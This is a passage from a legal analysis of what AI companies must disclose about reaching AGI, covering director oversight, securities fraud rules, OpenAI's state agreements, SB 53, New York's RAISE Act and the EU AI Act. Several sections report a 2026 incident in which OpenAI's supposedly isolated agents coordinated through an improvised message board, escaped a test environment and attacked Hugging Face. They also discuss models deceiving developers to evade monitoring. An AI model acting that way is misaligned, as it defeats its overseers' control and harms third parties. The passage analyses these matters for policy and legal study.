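The *Caremark* argument is weaker for the AGI milestone itself. Reaching AGI breaks no law, and courts have mostly used *Caremark* for legal compliance and safety. They have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business matters.

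In a 2023 case about harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe duties of oversight, which include reporting warning signs to the people above them. A chief executive who learns on Monday that the company may have AGI can reasonably take a day to check that the evaluations ran properly. Failing to tell the board before a share sale on Friday would be much harder to justify.

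#### Candour at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because, they said, he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered the board's ability to do its job. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Altman returned within days. In March 2024, OpenAI said that a law firm's review had found a breakdown in trust, and that the dismissal had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require removal. The episode establishes that the directors of a leading AI company could believe they weren't getting the facts and have no easy way to check, but not that anyone hid a breakthrough.

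#### What the safety committee knew in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in raises a similar problem for the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain describes two months of warnings inside OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

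Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier failures. Testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, in May 2026 is good evidence that it can act on what it hears. He said the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. But those delays came from reviews before a release. The July incident involved models that were being tested, and an employee who saw nothing alarming in the message board had no launch date to prompt a report.

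The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If employees see the two organisations that way, they may not think to tell the nonprofit when something goes wrong.

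OpenAI has since strengthened the nonprofit's board a little. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign group's assessment, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September, as the second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. It also reports that California's attorney general is investigating the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about OpenAI's safety incidents. Those inquiries may reveal what the committee was told and who told it.

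The unreleased system in the running case could fall through the same gap, since it is under test and has no launch date.

### Silence, half-truths and material facts

Rule 10b-5, the main fraud provision of federal securities law, protects people who buy and sell investments. It prohibits making false statements of material fact and leaving out facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. It covers shares in private companies as well as publicly traded ones.

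In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a company with no duty to disclose may decline to comment. Basic, a manufacturer, went wrong by publicly denying three times that it was discussing a merger when it was. Stockholders who sold after the first denial missed the higher price later paid in the merger.

*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) confirmed that saying nothing is not fraud under the rule on misleading statements, even when a separate regulation required the company to speak. Macquarie owned storage tanks for a type of fuel oil that a new international shipping rule would make much less useful. It didn't discuss the shipping rule in its reports, and its shares fell by about 41% after it disclosed lost business. The court unanimously distinguished pure omissions from half-truths, comparing a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth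 to the child admitting only that he had dessert.

An AI company that never discusses AGI makes a pure omission, but few companies are so disciplined. A chief executive who tells investors that progress is "steady" after seeing a result that meets the company's AGI definition has told a half-truth. A loose remark such as Greg Brockman's about the "AGI era" can lead investors to overestimate progress if they take it as fact.

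#### Multiplying probability by size

*Basic* also explains that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company as a whole. Suppose the company in the running case is worth $400 billion, and its directors think there is a 40% chance that outside experts would confirm the AGI claim. Confirmation would add $200 billion to the company's value through new sales, but ending the partner's licence would cost $40 billion.

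The expected effect is 40% of $160 billion, which is $64 billion or 16% of the company's value. That is clearly material. If the directors thought the chance was 1%, the expected effect would be $1.6 billion, or 0.4%, and they could reasonably disagree about whether it was material.

Courts don't apply this as a formula, and a net figure can hide too much. If the licence were also worth $200 billion, the two effects would cancel out, but any sensible investor would still want to know about both. Investors' opinions about AI companies are also unusually unstable, so a credible report of AGI could easily move the share price. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened 34% above the offer price and had lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

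### Private and listed companies

Anthropic debuted on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public that June. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has long been listed. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential preliminary paperwork for a public offering in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but by September Sam Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

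The difference matters because several disclosure rules don't apply to private companies:

| Rule | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements or half-truths when shares change hands | Yes | Yes |
| Full disclosure when asking stockholders to act | Yes | Yes |
| Current reports on specified events, usually within four business days | No | Yes |
| No selective disclosure to favoured investors | No | Yes |
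| Prompt disclosure of material news under exchange rules | No | Yes |

Even without listing its shares, a private company generally has to register and start reporting if it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 holders of record for a class of shares. Employees who received their shares as pay usually don't count, which helps companies like OpenAI stay below the 2,000-holder threshold.

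A listed company files current reports on Form 8-K with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form covers events such as a director's departure, a serious cybersecurity incident or the end of an important contract. It has no item for a scientific breakthrough, so AGI alone wouldn't require a report. A determination under an AGI clause could require one if it ended a major licence, because that would count as the end of an important contract.

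Exchange rules come closest to a general duty to announce. Nasdaq expects listed companies to disclose material information promptly, and its guidance mentions new products and discoveries. It accepts delay if the company can keep the information confidential and early publicity would harm a legitimate business aim. A board that wanted a few weeks to secure its computers would have a plausible case for delay. Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which relaxes some requirements about who sits on its board but not the disclosure requirement.

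Regulation FD, the SEC's rule on selective disclosure, stops a listed company from giving material news to fund managers or stockholders who might trade on it before the public knows. If an executive discloses something by accident, the company must generally publish it within a day or before the next day's trading. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential. A listed company could therefore warn its business partner or nonprofit parent about AGI without telling the public, provided they first agreed to confidentiality.

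#### Registration statements and redactions

A company selling shares to the public must file a registration statement, and here an omission alone can create liability, a contrast the Supreme Court drew in *Macquarie*. The law covers omissions of facts that the SEC's rules required the company to include. Those rules require the company to disclose the main risks of the investment and trends that management already knows about. If the company knew that a test result was about to end its largest licence, it could hardly leave that out.

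Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The criticism is fair as a matter of policy, but securities law was designed to protect buyers of securities, so a company that complies fully may still tell the public very little.

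A warning that something "could" happen also becomes misleading once it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet for describing security failures as a hypothetical risk after Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. A company that has already built AGI could likewise mislead investors by warning only that it might build it.

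Companies must usually also file their important contracts, but they can redact immaterial terms that they keep private, as Amazon did with its OpenAI milestone. They don't need the SEC's permission in advance, although it can ask to see the full text. OpenAI would find the same redaction harder to justify in its own filing, because a $35 billion payment matters a great deal to its investors. If the milestone is still relevant when OpenAI goes public, outsiders may finally read it in the registration statement.

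### Friday's share sale

Suppose the company in the running case is private. Securities law lets it keep the head of research's report to itself on Monday 14 December. But it is due to sell shares on Friday, and the law treats a company that sells shares while holding inside information very differently from one that only keeps quiet.

Insiders who trade with stockholders must disclose what they know or refrain from trading. Courts have applied the same rule to companies that sell their own shares. The buyers aren't stockholders until the sale is complete, but the Supreme Court has endorsed the view that it would make no sense to protect them only after the purchase.

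OpenAI could soon face this situation. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If Altman's forecast of an internal AGI by the end of the year comes true during the sale, OpenAI's lawyers will have to consider what to tell the buyers.

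The hypothetical buyers agreed on the price before Monday, which helps the company. Courts usually look at what a seller knew when both sides became bound, and nobody had reported AGI by then. If the buyers could not withdraw after signing, the news probably came too late to make the sale fraudulent.

Buyers in a private share sale normally have to pay only if the company's statements in the contract are still true at closing, and an officer often signs a certificate confirming that they are. Suppose the company stated that its main partner's licence was in force and that it knew of nothing likely to end it. If the board determines before closing that the system is AGI, the licence ends and the certificate would be false. If the board avoids voting even though the system passed the Schedule A evaluations, the licence stays in force, but the certificate would still be false because the company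 knows of something likely to end it.

Keeping the board ignorant wouldn't help either, because courts usually treat what a chief executive knows as known to the company. The certificate could be false even if no other director knew.

The company can solve this without a public announcement by telling the buyers in confidence before they pay, or by postponing the closing until it has checked the result. Either would be inconvenient, but much less so than a lawsuit from people who had just invested billions of dollars.

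Existing stockholders may have more to lose than the buyers. If the company sells $20 billion of new shares at the old valuation of $400 billion, the buyers get 20/420 of the company, or about 4.8%. If the AGI claim is true and the company was worth $560 billion before the sale, their stake is worth about $27.6 billion, and the extra $7.6 billion comes from the existing stockholders.

Even so, the directors must tell the existing stockholders only if the sale still needs a stockholder vote or if they are asking stockholders to waive a right to take part. Otherwise the directors' duty is to make an informed decision about whether to go ahead, so the chief executive must tell them before Friday. A chief executive who was also buying shares in the sale would be in serious difficulty, because Delaware allows a company to recover profits that insiders make from its confidential information.

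If the same company were listed and its board made the determination on Thursday, it would probably have to file a Form 8-K about the end of the licence by Wednesday 23 December. The filing would have to describe why the licence ended, so the public would learn about AGI from it.

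## What a company must tell the state

Because the company in the running case is private, its directors could share the news about AGI only with the buyers of its new shares. A government might still learn about the system if the company has promised an official to report such news or if a statute requires it to. OpenAI made promises of this kind when it reorganised, but they mostly concern who controls the company, while the statutes mostly concern danger.

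### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The California agreement, which the state published as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), contains six duties to give somebody information.

| What OpenAI must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever OpenAI Group's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives on the safety and security of AI and AGI | Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | No deadline stated |
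| A report that demonstrates progress toward the mission | The public | At least once a year |
| "Timely information" about operations and progress toward the mission | California's attorney general | Around regular meetings |
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right, and any material amendment to it | California's attorney general | Promptly |
| Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | California's attorney general | In advance |
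| Notice of four listed changes | California's attorney general | At least 21 days before the OpenAI Foundation consents |

Only the first of these duties mentions AGI. It requires disclosure to the committee's chair, who is not a state official, and the agreement does not require the chair to pass the information on to the attorney general.

The meetings are the attorney general's best chance of learning that OpenAI has built AGI, because an honest account of progress toward a mission about AGI could hardly leave that out. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet every quarter, "and more frequently as needed", and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. Beforehand, OpenAI must work with the attorney general's office to set an agenda and make sure the office has timely information.

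The weakness of quarterly meetings is that they can delay disclosure. If they are evenly spaced, the wait for the next meeting would average about six weeks and could reach three months. The attorney general can ask for an extra meeting but would need a reason to ask. It is debatable whether "timely" requires OpenAI to call before the next meeting.

The 21-day notice is much more precise. OpenAI's nonprofit must give it before consenting to any of these:

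- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduces the other rights of its special shares
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

Reaching AGI is not on the list. OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice before moving its head office to Nevada, but this term requires no notice about AGI. That is because each listed change needs the Foundation's consent, so OpenAI can give notice before the decision is made. A test result doesn't need anyone's consent, and a company can't give 21 days' notice of something it doesn't know will happen. It could give notice afterwards, but the agreement doesn't require that.

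The attorney general could still learn of an AGI claim through the notice required for one of the listed changes. Suppose the parent in the running case had signed the same agreement and decided on Thursday 17 December, because of the AGI claim, to let a larger company take control. If its notice arrived at 6 p.m. that day, it would count as filed on Friday, and the parent could not consent to the change before 8 January. The notice would have to include all the material facts the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. Leaving out the AGI claim would make the notice incomplete, so it would not count as filed and the 21 days would not begin.

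Under another term, the attorney general agreed not to object to the reorganisation on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts and that no material change made its information out of date. Building AGI would be a material change to almost any company, but the condition belongs to a promise about a transaction that closed in October 2025, so it probably doesn't require OpenAI to keep updating the information indefinitely. The condition would matter more if OpenAI had concealed that it already had AGI when it signed.

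Delaware's attorney general recorded that state's terms in a Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary lists the same information right for the committee's chair, but without the reference to AGI, and "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". It doesn't specify a notice period or mention regular meetings or an annual report. A technical milestone is not a change in corporate governance, so Delaware appears to have an even weaker claim than California to be told about AGI.

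### The first annual report

OpenAI's reorganisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The agreement requires a public report on the mission "at least annually", which most naturally means that the first was due by 28 October 2026. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published one. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so the company could argue that a report on its first year can come some weeks after the year ends, but that argument will be much weaker by spring 2027.

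There is therefore still no official account of how OpenAI measures progress toward its mission, whether it thinks it has reached AGI, or what it would do about the stop-and-assist commitment. Not For Private Gain wants the report to confirm that OpenAI still accepts the commitment and describe how it has prepared for it. The group also wants to know what OpenAI told the committee as each of this year's incidents came to light, and how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase on which the committee's approval right depends.

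OpenAI could publish a report without answering any of this. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, writing about OpenAI's new structure in general, points out that the board decides what to report about the interests it must weigh (Ebrahim, 2026). The California agreement is slightly stricter because it requires the report to "demonstrate" progress. It also requires the report to be fully public. Directors who would describe an unreleased system to an official in private have good reasons to leave it out of a report that rivals will read.

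#### Critics and OpenAI's reply

When the agreement was announced, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Critics doubted this well before the Hugging Face break-in. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

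The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". About six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. The complaint is reasonable as a judgement of character but legally weak, because the agreement required one more such director and OpenAI appointed one.

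Not For Private Gain is more cautious. It describes warning signs that the nonprofit isn't supervising the company closely enough, but gives credit for the delay of some models and says that much of the relevant information isn't public. That is probably the fairest assessment available. The officials who attend the quarterly meetings are the outsiders best placed to judge compliance, and they don't publish minutes.

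OpenAI has answered the criticism mainly by pointing to its safety work. It said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update its Preparedness Framework, and that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in. It also wrote to California's governor to support stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. The attorney general would not learn of a milestone any sooner as a result of these steps.

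The attorney general can demand information that OpenAI doesn't volunteer. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on the company in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). A subpoena can obtain far more than a meeting can, but an official has to know there is something to ask about, and the process takes time. When California sued OpenAI in November, it accused the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

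### What triggers a report under the statutes

Anthropic, Google and the company in the running case never signed OpenAI's agreements. Statutes apply to all of them if they are large enough. The main reporting duties look like this:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The public | $1 million per violation |
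| California's SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation |
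| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | A model meets a threshold for advanced capability, which the law presumes from training compute | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Each American duty in the table arises from a release, an incident or a risk assessment. On Monday 14 December, the invented company has no release date and has had no incident. It may have a risk assessment, so California's quarterly summary is the duty most likely to apply.

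### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties fall on companies that train such models and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which opens with a finding that public trust would benefit from information about "frontier AI capabilities". The duties themselves are narrower and concern catastrophic risk rather than capability.

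A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. It doesn't cover unemployment, though a system that could do most of the economy's paid work would put millions of people out of a job.

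#### Releases and incidents

When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Making a model available to a third party counts as releasing it, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The invented company could therefore let outside experts evaluate whether its system is AGI without having to publish a transparency report.

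The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. A critical safety incident must be one of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

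The law doesn't clearly require a report even for the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has reported an injury, or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for a report is deception, and lawyers could argue about whether agents that used an improvised message board and escaped a test environment were deceiving OpenAI or merely evading its controls. The law certainly doesn't require a report when a researcher concludes that a well-behaved system is AGI, since it doesn't clearly require one when hundreds of agents attack another company.

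The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. A company that monitors its systems badly gets a later deadline, although it may face other legal trouble for doing so.

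#### Risk from internal use

SB 53 covers systems that a company never releases. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists this requirement separately from the reports that companies must publish.

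Suppose the invented company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. If its researchers have assessed the danger of using the new system internally, the next summary is due on Thursday 31 December, 13 days after the share sale closes. It would have to cover the chance that the system evades control or attacks other computers. A good summary would probably say how autonomous and capable the system is, since both affect those risks. The company wouldn't have to mention AGI, the licence or the head of research's conclusion.

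The company might avoid even this by not carrying out an assessment, because the duty covers only assessments that exist. But that is risky under SB 53, which requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages risk from internal use, including how it reviews assessments before using a model extensively itself. If the company promises in its framework to assess a new model before staff use it widely, skipping the assessment would be a violation. The company may have more time if researchers are still only testing the system.

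Very few people would read the summary, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summary is exempt from California's public records law. The statute expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention these summaries. This confidentiality removes one of the better arguments against disclosure, that thieves and rivals could learn from the report.

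#### Promises that become law

Under SB 53, a company can give itself a duty to disclose AGI by writing one into its framework. The state could then penalise a breach. The company could remove the rule later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the framework's subject is catastrophic risk, a court might hesitate to enforce a clause about AGI that had nothing to do with danger.

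In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, identifies the models as a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

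OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for. As Forlini describes them, the published safety documents don't mention the tiers, so the allegation looks strong on the facts, though no court has ruled on it.

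Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is trivial for a company that raises billions of dollars. The publicity from a finding that it broke the law would probably hurt it more.

The new framework may also barely apply to a system like the one in the running case. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework mainly covers models released to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also applies to models used internally.

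#### False statements

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The rule covers only statements, so staying silent does not break it. A chief executive who tells reporters that AGI is years away, after being told otherwise, has probably not broken it either, because the remark is about capability. Reassuring them that none of the company's systems could act without supervision would come much closer to a violation.

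### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The shorter deadline makes no difference to the invented company. The law isn't in force during the week of 14 December, and even if the board waited until January, it would have no incident to report.

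Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. An auditor examining how a company tests its models might find a result that the company hasn't disclosed and that no incident report would reveal. But auditors look for failures to follow safety rules, and a system can meet a definition of AGI while the company follows every rule. Annual audits are also too infrequent to rely on when the board must make a decision within days.

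### The EU's two-week notice

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a milestone. Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as matching or exceeding the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That definition could be as disputed as "most economically valuable work", so the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities unless the company can show otherwise.

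The company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets the requirement or the company learns that it will. This solves several problems that defeated the AGI clauses in OpenAI's contracts:

- The trigger is a fact about the model, so nobody has to be hurt first and no board has to vote.
- The presumption depends on training compute, which the company can calculate.
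- The deadline can begin before the model crosses the threshold, because companies plan large training runs in advance.
- A company that thinks its model is an exception must make that argument with its notification, so the disagreement doesn't delay the notice.
- If a company stays silent, the Commission can classify the model itself, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

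The company must evaluate the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million for failing to notify, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

The hypothetical training run described earlier, on 100,000 chips, completes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It would pass the EU's threshold on the third day, so the company would have to notify the Commission by the 17th day. If the run lasted 90 days, the notice would be due more than ten weeks before training ended and anyone could test the finished system. California's threshold is ten times higher, and passing it doesn't by itself require the company to notify anyone.

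The notice is early because it contains so little. The Commission would learn from it that the company was training a very large model, as every leading AI company does, but couldn't learn whether the result was AGI. The Act doesn't require another notice when tests show that the model is far better than expected. In the running case, the Commission might have known about the system for months by 14 December without knowing why the board was meeting.

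The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that intends to sell its model in Europe should notify the regulator during training, since the duty can begin before release. A company that plans to keep a model to itself has a good argument that it owes no notice, so the regulator might not know the model exists. The invented company has no release date, but that doesn't mean it has no plan to release, and a regulator could reasonably ask for the business plan that justified the cost of training.

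The Commission has also had wider powers to investigate since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model if the company's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert, and it can demand access to the model or its source code. But *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), by the technology site The Next Web, describes these as powers over models already on the market. They would help little with a system that only the company's own staff can use.

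### Federal review and three proposals

The United States government examined Astra before its release, and Greg Brockman said officials had reported nothing that OpenAI needed to change. The Next Web notes that this is less reassuring than it sounds. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

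Unlike the OpenAI contracts, the review leaves the decision about which models qualify to the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, rather than to the company. The director uses classified tests, so a company can't easily train a model just to pass or fail them. But the director can't test a model that nobody has offered. With no release planned, the invented company has no particular reason to offer one that week, though it could do so voluntarily and keep the news from its competitors.

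Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more information. None was law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models. They differ in how likely that regulator would be to hear about a system like the one in the running case:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. AGI would come to the regulator's attention mainly if an evaluation revealed it.
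- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The application would inform the government, but a company could postpone it by postponing the release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about a system while the company was still testing it.

The SAFE AI Act therefore fits the running case best. An evaluator working beside the head of research might hear about the result on Monday, before most of the directors. But the evaluator might not have to report it as AGI, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

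## How courts read vague commitments

No statute in force requires the company in the running case to report AGI as such, so anyone who wants to be told will probably have to rely on a promise the company has made. Most promises about AGI are vague. Delaware judges address vagueness in a fairly settled order. They first ask whether the company bound itself, then whether the words are definite enough to enforce, and then what the words mean. After that, they consider how someone with discretion must use it, or whether to add a term that the parties left out.

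### Did the company bind itself?

A judge asks whether a reasonable outsider would conclude from the company's words and conduct that it meant to take on a legal obligation. The directors' private intentions don't matter. A contract also requires each side to give or promise something in exchange. A statement of principles on a website usually meets neither requirement, because the company addressed it to everyone and asked for nothing in return.

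A signed document can contain sentences that bind nobody. The California agreement opens with "whereas" paragraphs, in which OpenAI is "committed to creating jobs" and "excited" to deepen its commitment to the state. These paragraphs give the parties' reasons for signing, and the California Department of Justice could hardly sue to enforce them. The obligations come after the words "It is therefore agreed".

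The verb also matters, because "ensure" is much stronger than "seek to". But no company can guarantee that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a judge would probably read OpenAI's mission to ensure this as a purpose its directors must pursue, and wouldn't hold them liable merely because AGI turned out badly for someone.

### Are the words definite enough?

A court can't enforce a promise if it can't tell what would break it, but Delaware judges seldom refuse to enforce a signed contract for this reason. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene*, two drug companies had promised to negotiate a licence for a smallpox treatment in good faith, in line with a term sheet marked "non-binding". Once the drug looked valuable, SIGA demanded far better terms for itself. In 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court enforced the promise to negotiate, and in 2015 it upheld damages of $113 million. The OpenAI Charter leaves the details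 of its stop-and-assist commitment to later agreements, but that alone wouldn't make the commitment unenforceable if it were in a contract.

*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) is the best evidence that a judge could apply a phrase as loose as "most economically valuable work". Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed in 2017 to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. It could withdraw if Akorn suffered a "material adverse effect", a term the contract defined at length but without a numerical threshold. Akorn's revenue then fell more than 25% year over year in each of four consecutive quarters. Investigators also found serious problems with the data Akorn kept for regulators. The judge estimated that these problems would reduce Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21%.

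The Court of Chancery let Fresenius out of the deal, the first time a Delaware court had released a buyer on this ground, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed that December. The judge asked whether the harm was large and likely to last for years, then compared the figures. A judge could hear experts on AGI in the same way, but the result would be much harder to predict because nobody keeps audited accounts of what share of the economy's work a system can do.

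*Akorn* is a problem for a board that hopes to avoid deciding whether its company has AGI. If a contract depends on whether the company has AGI, rather than on whether the board has said so, a judge can decide without the board. This would take time, since even *Akorn*, which moved unusually fast, took more than seven months from Fresenius's withdrawal to the end of the appeal.

Akorn v. Fresenius is more favorable to a board that acts in its own interest. Akorn argued that Fresenius simply regretted the deal, but the argument failed because the harm to Akorn's business was real. Under a similar clause, a company that announced AGI to escape an expensive contract would probably be entitled to do so if it had in fact achieved AGI.

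### One meaning or two?

A term is ambiguous only if it has at least two reasonable meanings when read with the rest of the document. Disagreement between the parties is not enough. If the term has only one reasonable meaning, the judge applies it, even if technology has since changed. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court opinion, discusses a 1998 case about business partners who had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service". Regulators later created a new class of mobile phone licence, and the court in that case refused to extend the old term to cover it.

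If a negotiated contract is ambiguous, the judge turns to outside evidence, such as earlier drafts, what the parties told each other, how their industry uses the word and how they behaved before the dispute. A belief that one side kept to itself doesn't count. Not For Private Gain (2025) followed this order when it argued that OpenAI's purpose doesn't require building AGI. It relied first on the plain text of the certificate of incorporation, then offered the founders' public statements in case a reader found the text ambiguous.

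Investors often accept a document they had no chance to negotiate. Delaware courts resolve doubts about its meaning against the drafter and in favour of what investors could reasonably expect, because it would be unfair to use the drafter's private discussions as evidence against them. The Delaware Supreme Court stated this rule in *Norton v. K-Sea* (2013). K-Sea, an oil-barge partnership, had sold itself to a competitor, and investors objected that the business managing it received an extra $18 million for its special rights.

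The investors lost anyway. The partnership agreement conclusively presumed that the managers had acted in good faith if they relied on an expert's opinion, and they had obtained one. The rule about doubt helps only when the wording is unclear, and a well-advised drafter can leave very little unclear. The rule also favours investors rather than the public, so a buyer of shares in an AI company could use it to argue for a narrow reading of the mission if a broad reading would cost money.

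### Using discretion in good faith

When a document lets one party judge whether something has happened, Delaware courts require that party to act in good faith, however broadly the power is worded. LeGrow traces the rule to a 1948 case in which an underwriter could cancel a sale if, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court held that the underwriter still had to exercise that judgment sincerely and honestly. A 1984 decision, *Gilbert v. El Paso*, is closer to an AGI clause. It held that a party with discretion to determine whether a condition has occurred must do so in good faith.

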